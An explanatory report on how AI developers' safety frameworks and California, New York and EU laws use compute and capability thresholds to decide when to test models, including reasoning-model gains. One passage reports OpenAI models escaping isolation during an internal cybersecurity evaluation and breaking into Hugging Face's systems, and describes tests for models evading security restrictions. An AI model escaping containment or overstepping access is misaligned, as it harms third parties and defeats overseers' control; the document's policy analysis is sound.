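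Google DeepMind also wanted a safety buffer, so that a test would give a warning before a model could reach a CCL. The commentary sets this buffer at a minimum of sixfold in effective compute, the same as the interval between tests. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of effective compute and the tests give a warning from 10 units upward. A test at 9.9 units gives no warning, and the next test comes at 59.4, when the model is 1% short of the dangerous level. Anthropic's original design, with a sixfold buffer and a fourfold interval, left room for another 50% growth. A sixfold buffer was therefore just enough to produce a warning, but left no time to act on it unless the three-month rule had prompted an earlier test.

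Google has revised the framework three times, in February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026. The AGORA database's summary of version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) describes evaluations of how close a model is to a CCL but mentions no compute interval. This is weak evidence that Google had dropped the sixfold aim by that version, because the summary is two sentences long and could have left the interval out.

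The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* starts from the capability levels at which models could cause severe harm.

### Why two, four and six?

None of the three companies published measurements to support its number. OpenAI gave no reason for choosing two. Anthropic based its choice of four on its sixfold buffer, but later admitted that it could not confidently predict how large the buffer should be.

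The table shows the practical effect of the choice. The first column of results uses the scaling law with α set to 0.15, and the next two use the yearly growth rates in Anthropic's policies.

| Trigger | Reducible error removed between tests | Interval at 9-fold yearly growth | Interval at 35-fold yearly growth | Tests per hundredfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, twofold | 10% | 3.8 months | 2.3 months | 6.6 |
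| Anthropic, fourfold | 19% | 7.6 months | 4.7 months | 3.3 |
| Google DeepMind, sixfold | 24% | 9.8 months | 6.0 months | 2.6 |

OpenAI's twofold trigger would have required about two and a half times as many tests as Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger if both companies measured effective compute the same way, but they may not have. Google DeepMind combined several quantities through scaling laws, Anthropic changed its definition between versions, and OpenAI published no definition.

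The purposes of the tests may explain part of the difference. OpenAI wanted to catch any non-trivial change, which calls for a small factor. Anthropic and Google DeepMind wanted to avoid passing a dangerous level between two rounds of tests, so they could accept a larger factor if the tests gave a warning early enough. The staff and computing time needed for each round probably also influenced the choice of factor.

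A company could have based the interval on evidence by saving copies of a model at many points during training, running the same dangerous-capability tests on each, and recording the largest jump in scores across a twofold, fourfold or sixfold increase in compute. In a suitable interval, even the largest jump would be smaller than the gap between the warning score and the dangerous one. That interval would probably differ between biology and hacking, and it could change when the company changed its training methods. Choosing a single factor for all risks was therefore a judgement about how much testing was practical and prudent.

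### The industry's case for capability thresholds

By early 2025, capability thresholds had become the most common kind in safety frameworks. The industry body behind Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared them with three alternatives:

- **Compute thresholds** are easy to understand and measure, but better algorithms let developers build high-risk systems with less compute than people had expected. A compute threshold can therefore miss small dangerous models and flood evaluators with large harmless ones.
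- **Risk thresholds** limit the probability and size of harm, as aviation regulators do with catastrophic failures per flight hour. They are closest to what society cares about, but AI has no comparable record of past failures from which to estimate the probabilities.
- **Outcome-based thresholds** start from an intolerable result and the ways in which someone could use a model to bring it about. Testers then check whether the model makes one of those scenarios possible.

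The Forum considered capability thresholds an effective compromise. An ability such as giving clear instructions for making a deadly pathogen is more closely related to harm than the number of operations used in training, and easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe. The Forum acknowledged that capability thresholds alone may not account for how people will use a system after release.

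The Forum still saw a use for compute as an "initial filter" to pick out models that need a closer look, a position it took from Heim and Koessler. Capability thresholds cannot fill this narrow role, because a developer has to test a model to find out whether it has crossed one. The Forum left open how developers should combine the different kinds of threshold.

The comparison also omits that the factors of two, four and six determined when a company should test again, whereas a capability threshold determines which test results should lead to stronger safeguards. A company that replaces a compute interval with capability thresholds therefore still needs a rule for when to test.

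### OpenAI's clause disappears

Two months later, OpenAI removed its effective-compute trigger in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), whose log of twelve key changes does not mention the removal. OpenAI noted that it had adopted reports on capabilities and safeguards similar to those in Anthropic's policy, but it did not adopt the fourfold rule that Anthropic was still using.

Under version 2, OpenAI tests a new or changed deployment if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing report on safeguards covers the risks. It gave four examples:

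- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any agentic system (one that carries out tasks by itself) that substantially advances the frontier, including significant ones that only staff use
- a major change in how people can use an existing model, such as releasing its weights
- a small update or distilled model with an unexpectedly large gain in capability

The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, decides unclear cases.

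OpenAI did not explain why it dropped the doubling clause, but it did explain why it needed a different kind of testing. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced version 2, OpenAI wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs". It responded with automated tests that it could run frequently and slower expert studies to check that those tests measured the right things. Improvements made without major training runs may never double a model's training compute, which is a good reason to doubt the old clause.

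The new rule covers more sources of improvement, but it is partly circular, because someone must already have measured a gain to know that a small update has brought an unexpectedly large one. Detecting a doubling of effective compute also takes some measurement, but developers can forecast the doubling before a run and do not need to suspect a particular danger first.

OpenAI also changed when it tests its models. In 2023 it promised tests before, during and after training. Version 2 is mainly about deployment, and OpenAI tests a model in development only if the company's forecasts suggest that the model could pose a severe risk before release.

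Legal requirements brought compute back into OpenAI's rules. In May 2026 the company published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets Californian and European requirements and covers the models that those laws define, partly by compute. OpenAI contrasted this with its Preparedness Framework, which "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds". In announcing the new document, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

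### How fast is dangerously fast?

In 2023, OpenAI defined dangerous AI research by what a model could do in a test, such as finding a twofold efficiency improvement. In 2025, it replaced this definition with two levels of AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High level when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. Models at this level require stronger security.

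OpenAI defines the Critical level as fully automated AI research, shown by either of two signs. The early sign is an AI agent that does research better than any human scientist. The late sign is that, for several months, generational improvements such as the step from OpenAI's reasoning model o1 to o3 take one-fifth as long as equivalent progress took in 2024. The company's example is four weeks per generation, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace. Once a model reaches this level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

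*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critical essay, takes "several months" to mean six and estimates that about three years' worth of progress would happen before the late sign triggered the threshold. Six months at five times the normal speed would account for two and a half of those years. OpenAI would have gone through six generations of models in that time.

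The old doubling clause would have triggered tests much sooner. If effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, two and a half years of progress multiply it by 9^2.5, or 243. That is almost eight doublings, so the 2023 clause would have required seven rounds of tests before the 2025 framework's late sign appeared. The early sign might come first, but only if OpenAI had a convincing test for a superhuman researcher.

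The essay also objects that OpenAI did not define a generational improvement or say how to tell whether two improvements are equivalent. A company could release smaller improvements more often, which would shorten the time between releases without any acceleration in development. Anthropic's threshold is lower, at twice the normal pace, but a doubling is harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. A fivefold speed-up would be easier to recognise but would leave the company less time to respond.

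Google also treats AI research as a separate area of concern. Its 2024 framework had CCLs for machine learning research, autonomy, biosecurity and cybersecurity. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* now groups research risks with misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and keeps misuse by people separate. A CCL marks the point at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards, so Google's general definition depends on the model's capabilities rather than its training compute.

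### A capability threshold in use

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Before it had a final answer, the company began monitoring all use of Astra with tools and paused many Astra workloads until they met a stricter security standard, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra*, making Astra its first model at the Critical level.

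These precautions depended on evidence about Astra's abilities, not on a compute figure. They also show how quickly a framework can become outdated. In 2025 OpenAI expected to update the Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached Critical. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on August 18 that the company was still rewriting it.

OpenAI introduced another kind of relative trigger at the same time. It required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools if a model was "of Sol capability or higher", where Sol is an earlier OpenAI model. Like Anthropic's reference to Claude Opus 4.5, this rule requires staff to judge whether two models with different strengths are equally capable.

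### Reviews between stages of development

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The review covers the model and the safeguards. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or decide not to release the model.

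The step from research to internal deployment is a trigger based on what a model can access. During research, OpenAI trains and tests the model in an isolated environment without internet access. When staff start using it for ordinary work, the model can access the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. It tests for particular failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of real coding work to see how the model would have acted.

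This trigger applies regardless of how much compute the model used or how efficiently it was trained. It also comes before the model starts working directly on the systems OpenAI uses to build later models, which makes it a sensible checkpoint when AI does part of the research. To apply it, OpenAI only needs to know that staff are about to use a model outside its isolated environment, so the company doesn't have to measure effective compute or agree on what counts as a generation.

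A change of stage, however, doesn't show how much more capable a model has become. Minor and major models both need a review, and a model can improve a great deal within one stage. Research can also involve larger set-ups than any product. OpenAI's example is the 10,000 agents it used on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

An incident in July 2026 shows why a review at the end of research may come too late. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI models escaped their isolation and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. 日本時事新聞 reports that the main model was a research model, similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI did not plan to release. A review required before staff could use the model would not yet have been due. A compute trigger measured from Sol might not have fired either, if similar scale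 meant similar effective compute. More frequent testing would not have been enough to prevent the break-in, because it happened during a test.

OpenAI has since strengthened the isolation and now monitors all frontier-model inference in research. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on September 28, argues for a checkpoint within the research stage, where developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was working on a framework to make this a rule.

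## The fixed legal lines that decide which models need a safety framework

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their first frameworks voluntarily, and each company could change its compute trigger on its own. California and New York have since passed laws that require the largest developers to publish and follow a framework. The European Union (EU) requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce severe risks. All three jurisdictions decide which models are covered using a fixed amount of training compute, which is 10^26 operations in California and New York and 10^25 in the EU.

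### Who has to publish a framework

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) defines a frontier model as a general model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts a training run intended to be that large, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer must publish a framework if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

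The company must explain in its framework how it defines and tests for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies, and how it manages risks from using its models internally. It must review the framework every year and publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. In 2025, OpenAI removed its doubling clause without including the removal in its list of key changes, which would be harder to do under this rule. Frontier developers with less revenue only have to publish basic facts about each model they release, such as its intended uses.

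SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It sets no compute interval between tests, and each company chooses its own capability thresholds and testing schedule.

These duties apply to each frontier model, so a large developer doesn't have to send California a report on a model trained with less compute than the threshold. If California's counting method gives the same result as McCandlish's, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were not covered. Anthropic can still apply its framework to them. California encourages companies to report serious incidents with smaller models but does not require it.

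New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on March 27, 2026. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the text of the amendments, copies California's revenue limit and definition of a frontier model. New York is stricter in other ways, such as giving developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California.

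The original RAISE Act also had a cost threshold, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It covered a model only if the training compute cost more than $100 million. At the 2024 prices that Heim and Koessler used, $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. A cost threshold exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper, so switching to California's definition made the law's coverage more stable.

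### The European presumption

The EU's AI Act has extra rules for developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", who must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act's *Article 51* applies this label to any model with "high impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP.

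A company can challenge the presumption. The European Commission (2025) said in its July guidelines that a company must notify it within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the line. The company may argue that the model is exceptionally weak for its compute, but it has to supply the evidence and comply with the rules while the Commission decides. It cannot argue that its safeguards make the model harmless.

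The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as having systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. California and New York have no equivalent way to correct false negatives. However, a developer's duty to notify the Commission depends on training compute, so the Commission may have to discover a risky model below the threshold without the developer's notice.

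The law defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, a level the Commission expects to rise. The compute threshold stays fixed until someone changes it. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP may have been among the most advanced in 2023 and be far behind in 2026, but it is still presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Code offers specific measures for meeting the obligations. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, also from the European Commission, says most of the relevant companies have signed it. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand access to models, order them off the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15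 million, whichever is higher.

The guidelines say that risk assessment should begin when the large pretraining run starts and continue throughout the model's life. They suggest more thorough assessments "at regular intervals and before key decisions", and do not tie them to a twofold or fourfold increase in compute. This is closer to OpenAI's reviews between stages of development than to the old relative triggers.

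### What counts toward the total

The European guidelines cover how to count compute in much more detail than the two state laws do. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning by the same developer | counts | counts |
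| Generating synthetic training data | counts unless the data are public | no explicit rule |
| Safety tests | does not count | no explicit rule |
| Training a "teacher" model for distillation | does not count | no explicit rule |
| Research that humans learn from | does not count | no explicit rule |
| Research by AI agents | unclear | no explicit rule |

The Commission's general rule asks companies to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, especially compute that directly updates its parameters. The annex on counting does not mention reinforcement learning, but it updates the parameters, so it counts. During reinforcement learning, the model also uses compute to generate the attempts it learns from. The annex does not mention these attempts, but they resemble private synthetic data, and the general rule suggests counting the compute used to generate them.

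Synthetic data is training material produced by an AI model. If a company generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, the Commission wants it to count the compute for all 100. A model with 200 billion parameters uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP per token, so generating 10 trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. That is 40% of the European threshold, even if the company discards most of the text.

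In California and New York, the compute total must include the original training run, later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications". Neither definition mentions synthetic data. A company could argue that the compute used to generate such data doesn't count because it is used before training, and a regulator could reply that it does count because the data exist only to train the model.

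The Commission accepts a 30% margin of error in estimates of training compute, so a company that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used slightly more than 10^25. Two companies with almost identical models near the 10^25 threshold could therefore reach different conclusions about their duties.

### Research by AI agents

The Commission excludes compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. The guidelines do not mention research by AI agents.

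Suppose a company's agents use 9 × 10^24 FLOP on small training experiments. They discover a method three times as efficient as the old one and write the code for the final run, which uses 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The old method would have needed 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to produce an equally good model.

On a literal reading, the exception does not apply, because agents learnt the lessons. The experiments contributed to the model's capabilities, so their compute would count under the general rule and bring the total to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European line. The company could answer that its staff reviewed the results and that the experiments never updated the final model's parameters. If that argument holds, only the final run counts and the model is below the line. The Commission describes its exclusions as examples that may change as technology evolves, so it could settle the question by revising the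 guidelines.

California's and New York's laws have the same gap at ten times the scale. If the agents' experiments took 9 × 10^25 operations and the final run took 6 × 10^25, the most natural reading of both laws is that only the final run counts. The Frontier Model Forum's exclusion of discarded versions supports this reading.

Counting the compute that agents use for research would be difficult because one discovery can improve every model that a company trains afterwards, and there is no obvious way to divide the compute used to find it among them. A higher total also would not necessarily mean a more capable model, since a small experiment can lead to a large gain when a much bigger one leads to nothing.

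The European guidelines are clearer about agents that produce training material. If agents write practice problems that the company keeps private and uses to train the model, the guidelines count the compute used to write them.

It is also unclear whether the European rules cover models that a company uses only for its own research. The rules apply to models placed on the market, which, according to the European Commission's guidelines, includes use in internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others. The Commission does not explain whether designing the next commercial model is such a process. California, by contrast, expects a framework to cover risks from internal use.

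### Modified and distilled models

When a company improves its own model, the European Commission treats the result as the same model and adds the new compute to the old total. When a different company modifies the model, it takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the modification would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP. If the second company can neither find out nor estimate the original training compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is one-third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

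The Commission made this limit relative because modifying a large model with a given amount of data takes more compute than modifying a small one. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had a fixed limit, but the governor vetoed it. Under that bill, fine-tuning a covered model with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have created a new covered model, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article.

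The one-third limit is high, and the Commission acknowledged in 2025 that few modifications might reach it. In 2024 Heim and Koessler cited estimates that changes made after pretraining could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, although they usually use far less than a third of the original training compute. Reinforcement learning on existing base models has since brought large gains too. A second company could therefore change a model's abilities considerably without taking on a developer's duties.

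California's rule for modified models is less clear. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks whether a company that fine-tunes an open-weight model (one that anyone can download) must count the compute used to train the original. The law seems to require this, but the company may not know the figure. Alibaba, for example, did not disclose the compute used to train its Qwen models. Curl points out that under this reading, Airbnb could become a frontier developer by fine-tuning Qwen for customer service. But if the original compute did not count, companies could offer models close to the frontier with little oversight. Curl suggests counting all the compute but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business.

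Distillation raises a similar problem, because a small model distilled from a stronger one can become nearly as capable with much less compute. Curl thinks California may need to count the compute used to train the stronger model. Otherwise, a developer could train a large model and release a distilled version below the threshold. The European guidelines explicitly exclude that compute, although they count the compute used to generate private training data with the stronger model. A distilled model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP in total would not trigger the European presumption even if the stronger model had been trained with 2 × 10^26.

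### How the numbers can change

The European Commission can change the 10^25 line through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, citing better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. As of July 27, 2026, the official text still has 10^25. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but that it had not committed to doing so.

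California's Department of Technology can only recommend a change. An analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes the department's role as offering guidance to the Legislature, which would have to amend the law. Curl's article proposes that the department itself adopt a new definition, which goes beyond that role. The department's first report is due by January 1, 2027, and it accepted public comments until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. In August, an official state tracker, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no report as filed.

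The criteria for California's review favour keeping raw compute. The department has to prefer definitions that are simple, verifiable by outsiders, and clear enough for a developer to know before training whether the law will apply. Effective compute and capability tests do poorly on all three. The department also has to consider whether the definition still covers frontier models, and McCandlish's disclosure is a strong argument for changing it. A lower compute threshold would satisfy all of these criteria for a time.

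New York's 10^26 figure is also set in the statute. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will publish annual reports from January 2028, in which it can recommend updates. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has broad rulemaking authority, which could help it clarify how developers should count compute.

### The first-filter argument and its critics

The main academic dispute about fixed lines dates from 2024. Hooker, an AI researcher, questioned whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker was partly right but had misjudged the thresholds' purpose, which was to serve as a first filter. They thought a regulator could also require precautions based on compute, as long as the precautions could be lifted if tests showed they were unnecessary.

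Using compute as a first filter is a good answer to the objection that compute does not measure risk, because later tests will identify the harmless models that the filter lets through. It is a weaker answer to the objection that thresholds become obsolete, since a dangerous model below the line may never be tested. Heim and Koessler accepted that better algorithms would weaken the link between compute and capability, but expected this to happen gradually. They recommended updating the thresholds and combining compute with other measures, such as capability tests or the number of users.

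*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* also treats a threshold as a filter and says it needs a mechanism for updating it. It cites research from before the recent acceleration, which found that better algorithms were worth a doubling of training compute every nine months, or about a tenfold gain in efficiency over 30 months. At that rate, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP when the EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024 would take about 10^24 in December 2026, and at least one developer has since trained a strong base model with roughly that amount. In the 15 months since California's governor signed SB 53, the compute needed for a capability at the state's 10^26 threshold would have fallen to about 3 × 10^25.

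Evidence from 2026 supports Hooker's warning about obsolescence more than Heim and Koessler's expectation of gradual change. Pretraining progress has accelerated sharply at OpenAI, and Anthropic has advanced the frontier with models below California's compute threshold. Heim and Koessler's case for an early, checkable filter is still sound, but it depends on governments updating their thresholds in time, and none of the three governments has.

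### More models above the line and more capability below it

In his April article, Bertuzzi reported that tens of models were expected to cross the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP within months. As chips improve and budgets grow, more companies can afford to train models with that much compute, including companies well behind the leaders.

A simplified example shows how quickly the number can rise. Suppose developers release 30 models a year, with training compute spread evenly (on a logarithmic scale) between one-thousandth of the largest run and the largest run itself. Each tenfold range contains ten models. The fixed line starts at one-tenth of the largest run, and training compute grows fourfold a year across the whole range, about the rate Heim and Koessler reported in 2024. The last column uses a relative line, which stays at one-tenth of the largest run.

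| Year | Largest run compared with the fixed line | New models above the fixed line | New models above the relative line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 40 times | 16 | 10 |
| 2 | 160 times | 22 | 10 |
| 3 | 640 times | 28 | 10 |
| Total | | 76 | 40 |

By year 3, the fixed line covers almost every new model, and most of them are far behind the frontier. Many would be false positives under the EU's definition of high-impact capabilities, which is relative to the most advanced models. But they may still be dangerous. If a model could help someone make a weapon in 2023, an equally capable model can still do so in 2026, even if better ones exist. A regulator that wants to know about every model with a given dangerous ability therefore has less reason to raise the line than one that wants to watch only the most capable models.

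A line set relative to the largest training run keeps the number of covered models manageable, but developers could apply it only if they knew the size of that run, which companies usually keep secret. A regulator would have to collect the figures and regularly publish a new line. The line would also rise with the largest run, so a company with very efficient methods could stay below it while building one of the most capable models.

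Better efficiency causes false negatives under either kind of line, because a company can reach a dangerous capability with less compute. Moving the line up or down only trades one error for the other. The EU can partly avoid this trade-off by accepting challenges from developers above the line and designating dangerous models below it. In California and New York, whether a model counts as a frontier model depends only on its total compute.

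## Reasoning models and large gains on a similar base model

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, answers most questions straight away. The company's next major models, o1 and o3, are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. By April 2025, when OpenAI released o3, its models had become much more capable, although the base models (the models after pretraining) had hardly improved. A trigger based on pretraining would have missed this change.

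### Nearly equal loss, very different scores

In December 2026, Kaplan compared the pretraining loss of several models with their scores on a capabilities index. The research group Epoch AI created the original Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number. Anthropic calculates its own version, the AECI. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post. Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026) gives matching figures, with the Claude scores rounded.

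| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The losses are comparable only within one company, because OpenAI and Anthropic measure them on different data. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) adds that Anthropic ran the capability tests on Claude in its best internal set-up and on OpenAI's models in the public set-up. This difference probably favours Claude. Neither problem affects the comparison of o3 with GPT-4o.

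Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports ECI scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5. If the AECI has a similar scale, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 are slightly more than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The 22 points don't mean that o3 is 17% more capable than GPT-4o, because an index point has no natural unit.

The scaling law gives a rough idea of how little of this gain a loss-based trigger would register. Using L = E + A·C^(−α), the growth in effective compute from GPT-4o to o3 is

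((0.904 − E) / (0.902 − E))^(1/α)

E, the loss that no amount of training can remove, must be below 0.732, because an unreleased OpenAI model reached that loss in November 2026. With E at 0.73 and α at 0.15, effective compute grew by about 8%. Even if E were 0.876, the loss of GPT-4.5, the growth would be only 1.6-fold. Both are below the three companies' triggers of twofold, fourfold and sixfold growth.

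GPT-4.5, by contrast, was in Redwood Research's view perhaps the only model of its time with a solid tenfold increase in effective compute, enough to set off any of the three triggers. Setting them off would have been reasonable, since GPT-4.5 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. But o3 would not have set off the same triggers, even though it gained more than twice as much.

Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. Low loss is therefore a good reason to test a model, but skipping the tests because loss hasn't changed could miss new capabilities.

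Loss and capability have moved together more closely in 2026. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, loss fell from 0.250 to 0.237 and the AECI score rose from 169.9 to 179.4. Anthropic's best internal model in November had a loss of 0.225 and a score of 186.3. 机器之心 gives both figures for seven Claude models from this period, and in every pair but one, the model with the lower loss had the higher score. The exception is an internal model from August, which scored lower than Opus 5.5 despite its lower loss. The link between loss and capability can therefore hold for a while and then fail when a company finds another way to improve its models.

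### How reinforcement learning adds capability

In the university lecture *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) lists three main methods for improving a pretrained model. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates good answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns which of several answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with a known answer or code that must pass a test.

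In a simple version, this third method works as follows:

1. The base model makes ten attempts at a maths problem, writing out its reasoning each time.
2. A program checks the answers. It gives a correct attempt a reward of 1 and a wrong one a reward of 0.
3. If one attempt succeeds, the average reward is 0.1. The successful attempt is 0.9 above the average, and each failed one is 0.1 below it.
4. The training program adjusts the model's parameters so that the successful attempt becomes more likely and the failed ones less likely, in proportion to those differences.
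5. The developer repeats this with many problems.

These steps don't involve a new pretraining run. They change the model's parameters, but the pretraining loss describes the base model before these changes, so it stays the same however well the steps work.

After enough rounds of RL, the model may solve most problems of a kind that it used to solve once in ten attempts. It also learns general habits that lead to correct answers, such as checking a result or abandoning an approach that isn't working. Redwood Research left open whether RL mostly brings out abilities that the base model already has. One reader doubted that it does, partly because RL had worked well in AI systems before modern language models.

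Testers can get more warning of a gain from RL if the base model already solves the problem fairly often. If it succeeds in 10% of attempts, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. A test that allows 20 attempts would then reveal much of the ability that RL later makes reliable. If the base model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, the chance falls to about 2%, and the test would probably show nothing.

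### Gains from longer reasoning

A reasoning model can also improve its answers by using more inference compute. Each token takes about 2N FLOP, where N is the number of parameters, and can build on all the tokens before it. A model with 200 billion parameters uses about 2 × 10^14 FLOP for an answer of 500 tokens. If it writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning first, it uses about 40 times as much.

Lambert shows an OpenAI chart from September 2024 in which o1's accuracy on the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rises with both training compute and the compute spent on answering. Their effects are hard to separate because RL teaches a model to use long reasoning well.

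Suppose an old model solves 20% of a set of problems with short reasoning and 25% with long reasoning, while a new version trained with more RL solves 35% with short reasoning and 70% with long. Training has added 15 percentage points if both models reason briefly, and 45 if both reason at length. Longer reasoning adds 5 points for the old model and 35 for the new one. A company reporting the gain from training therefore has to compare the models at the same amount of reasoning and state that amount.

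The 22-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 combines both effects. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference to RL. That is fair if RL gets credit for teaching the model to reason at length, but the scores alone do not show how much o3 would have gained with short answers.

Gains from inference can also continue after a company finishes its tests. Users with more inference compute than the testers had can let the same model reason for longer or make more attempts, so a test result holds only up to the amount of inference compute used in the test. Companies can reduce this problem by testing with more inference compute than they expect users to have. A training-compute trigger cannot detect these gains, because training compute doesn't change.

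### How much compute did RL add?

The cost of RL depends mainly on the number and length of the attempts. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and training on it another 6N, so the total is roughly

C(RL) ≈ 8N × problems × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt

For a model with 200 billion parameters, each RL attempt of 10,000 tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP. A run with 100,000 problems and 64 attempts at each would need about 10^23 FLOP, less than 1% of the 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to pretrain such a model on 15 trillion tokens. Using 10^25 FLOP on RL would require about 625 million attempts.

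OpenAI has not published the total training compute for its reasoning models, but it reported using ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for o1. Redwood Research guessed that o3's RL run took about as much compute as GPT-4's pretraining. The table combines these two figures, assuming that the base models of GPT-4o, o1 and o3 each took as much pretraining compute as GPT-4 (written as P) and that GPT-4o's RL compute was negligible.

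| Model | RL compute | Total training compute | Total compared with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | close to 0 | P | 1 |
| o1 | 0.1P | 1.1P | 1.1 times |
| o3 | P | 2P | 2 times |
| Hypothetical model with 30 times o3's RL compute | 30P | 31P | 31 times |

On these figures, a trigger based on total training compute would have missed o1, although o1 accounts for 15.5 of the 22 points. A twofold trigger would only just have fired for o3 if the company had last tested GPT-4o. If it had also tested o1, compute would have grown 1.8-fold since that test, too little to fire the twofold trigger. Fourfold and sixfold triggers would not have fired in either case.

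The estimate for o3 is uncertain. Redwood measured RL by chip time, and chips usually complete fewer operations per hour in RL than in pretraining. If they completed half as many, o3's total would be 1.5P. If the RL run was three times as large as Redwood guessed, the total would be 4P, enough for a fourfold trigger. The base models also differed somewhat, since Redwood thought o3 was probably built on GPT-4.1, a slightly better model than GPT-4o.

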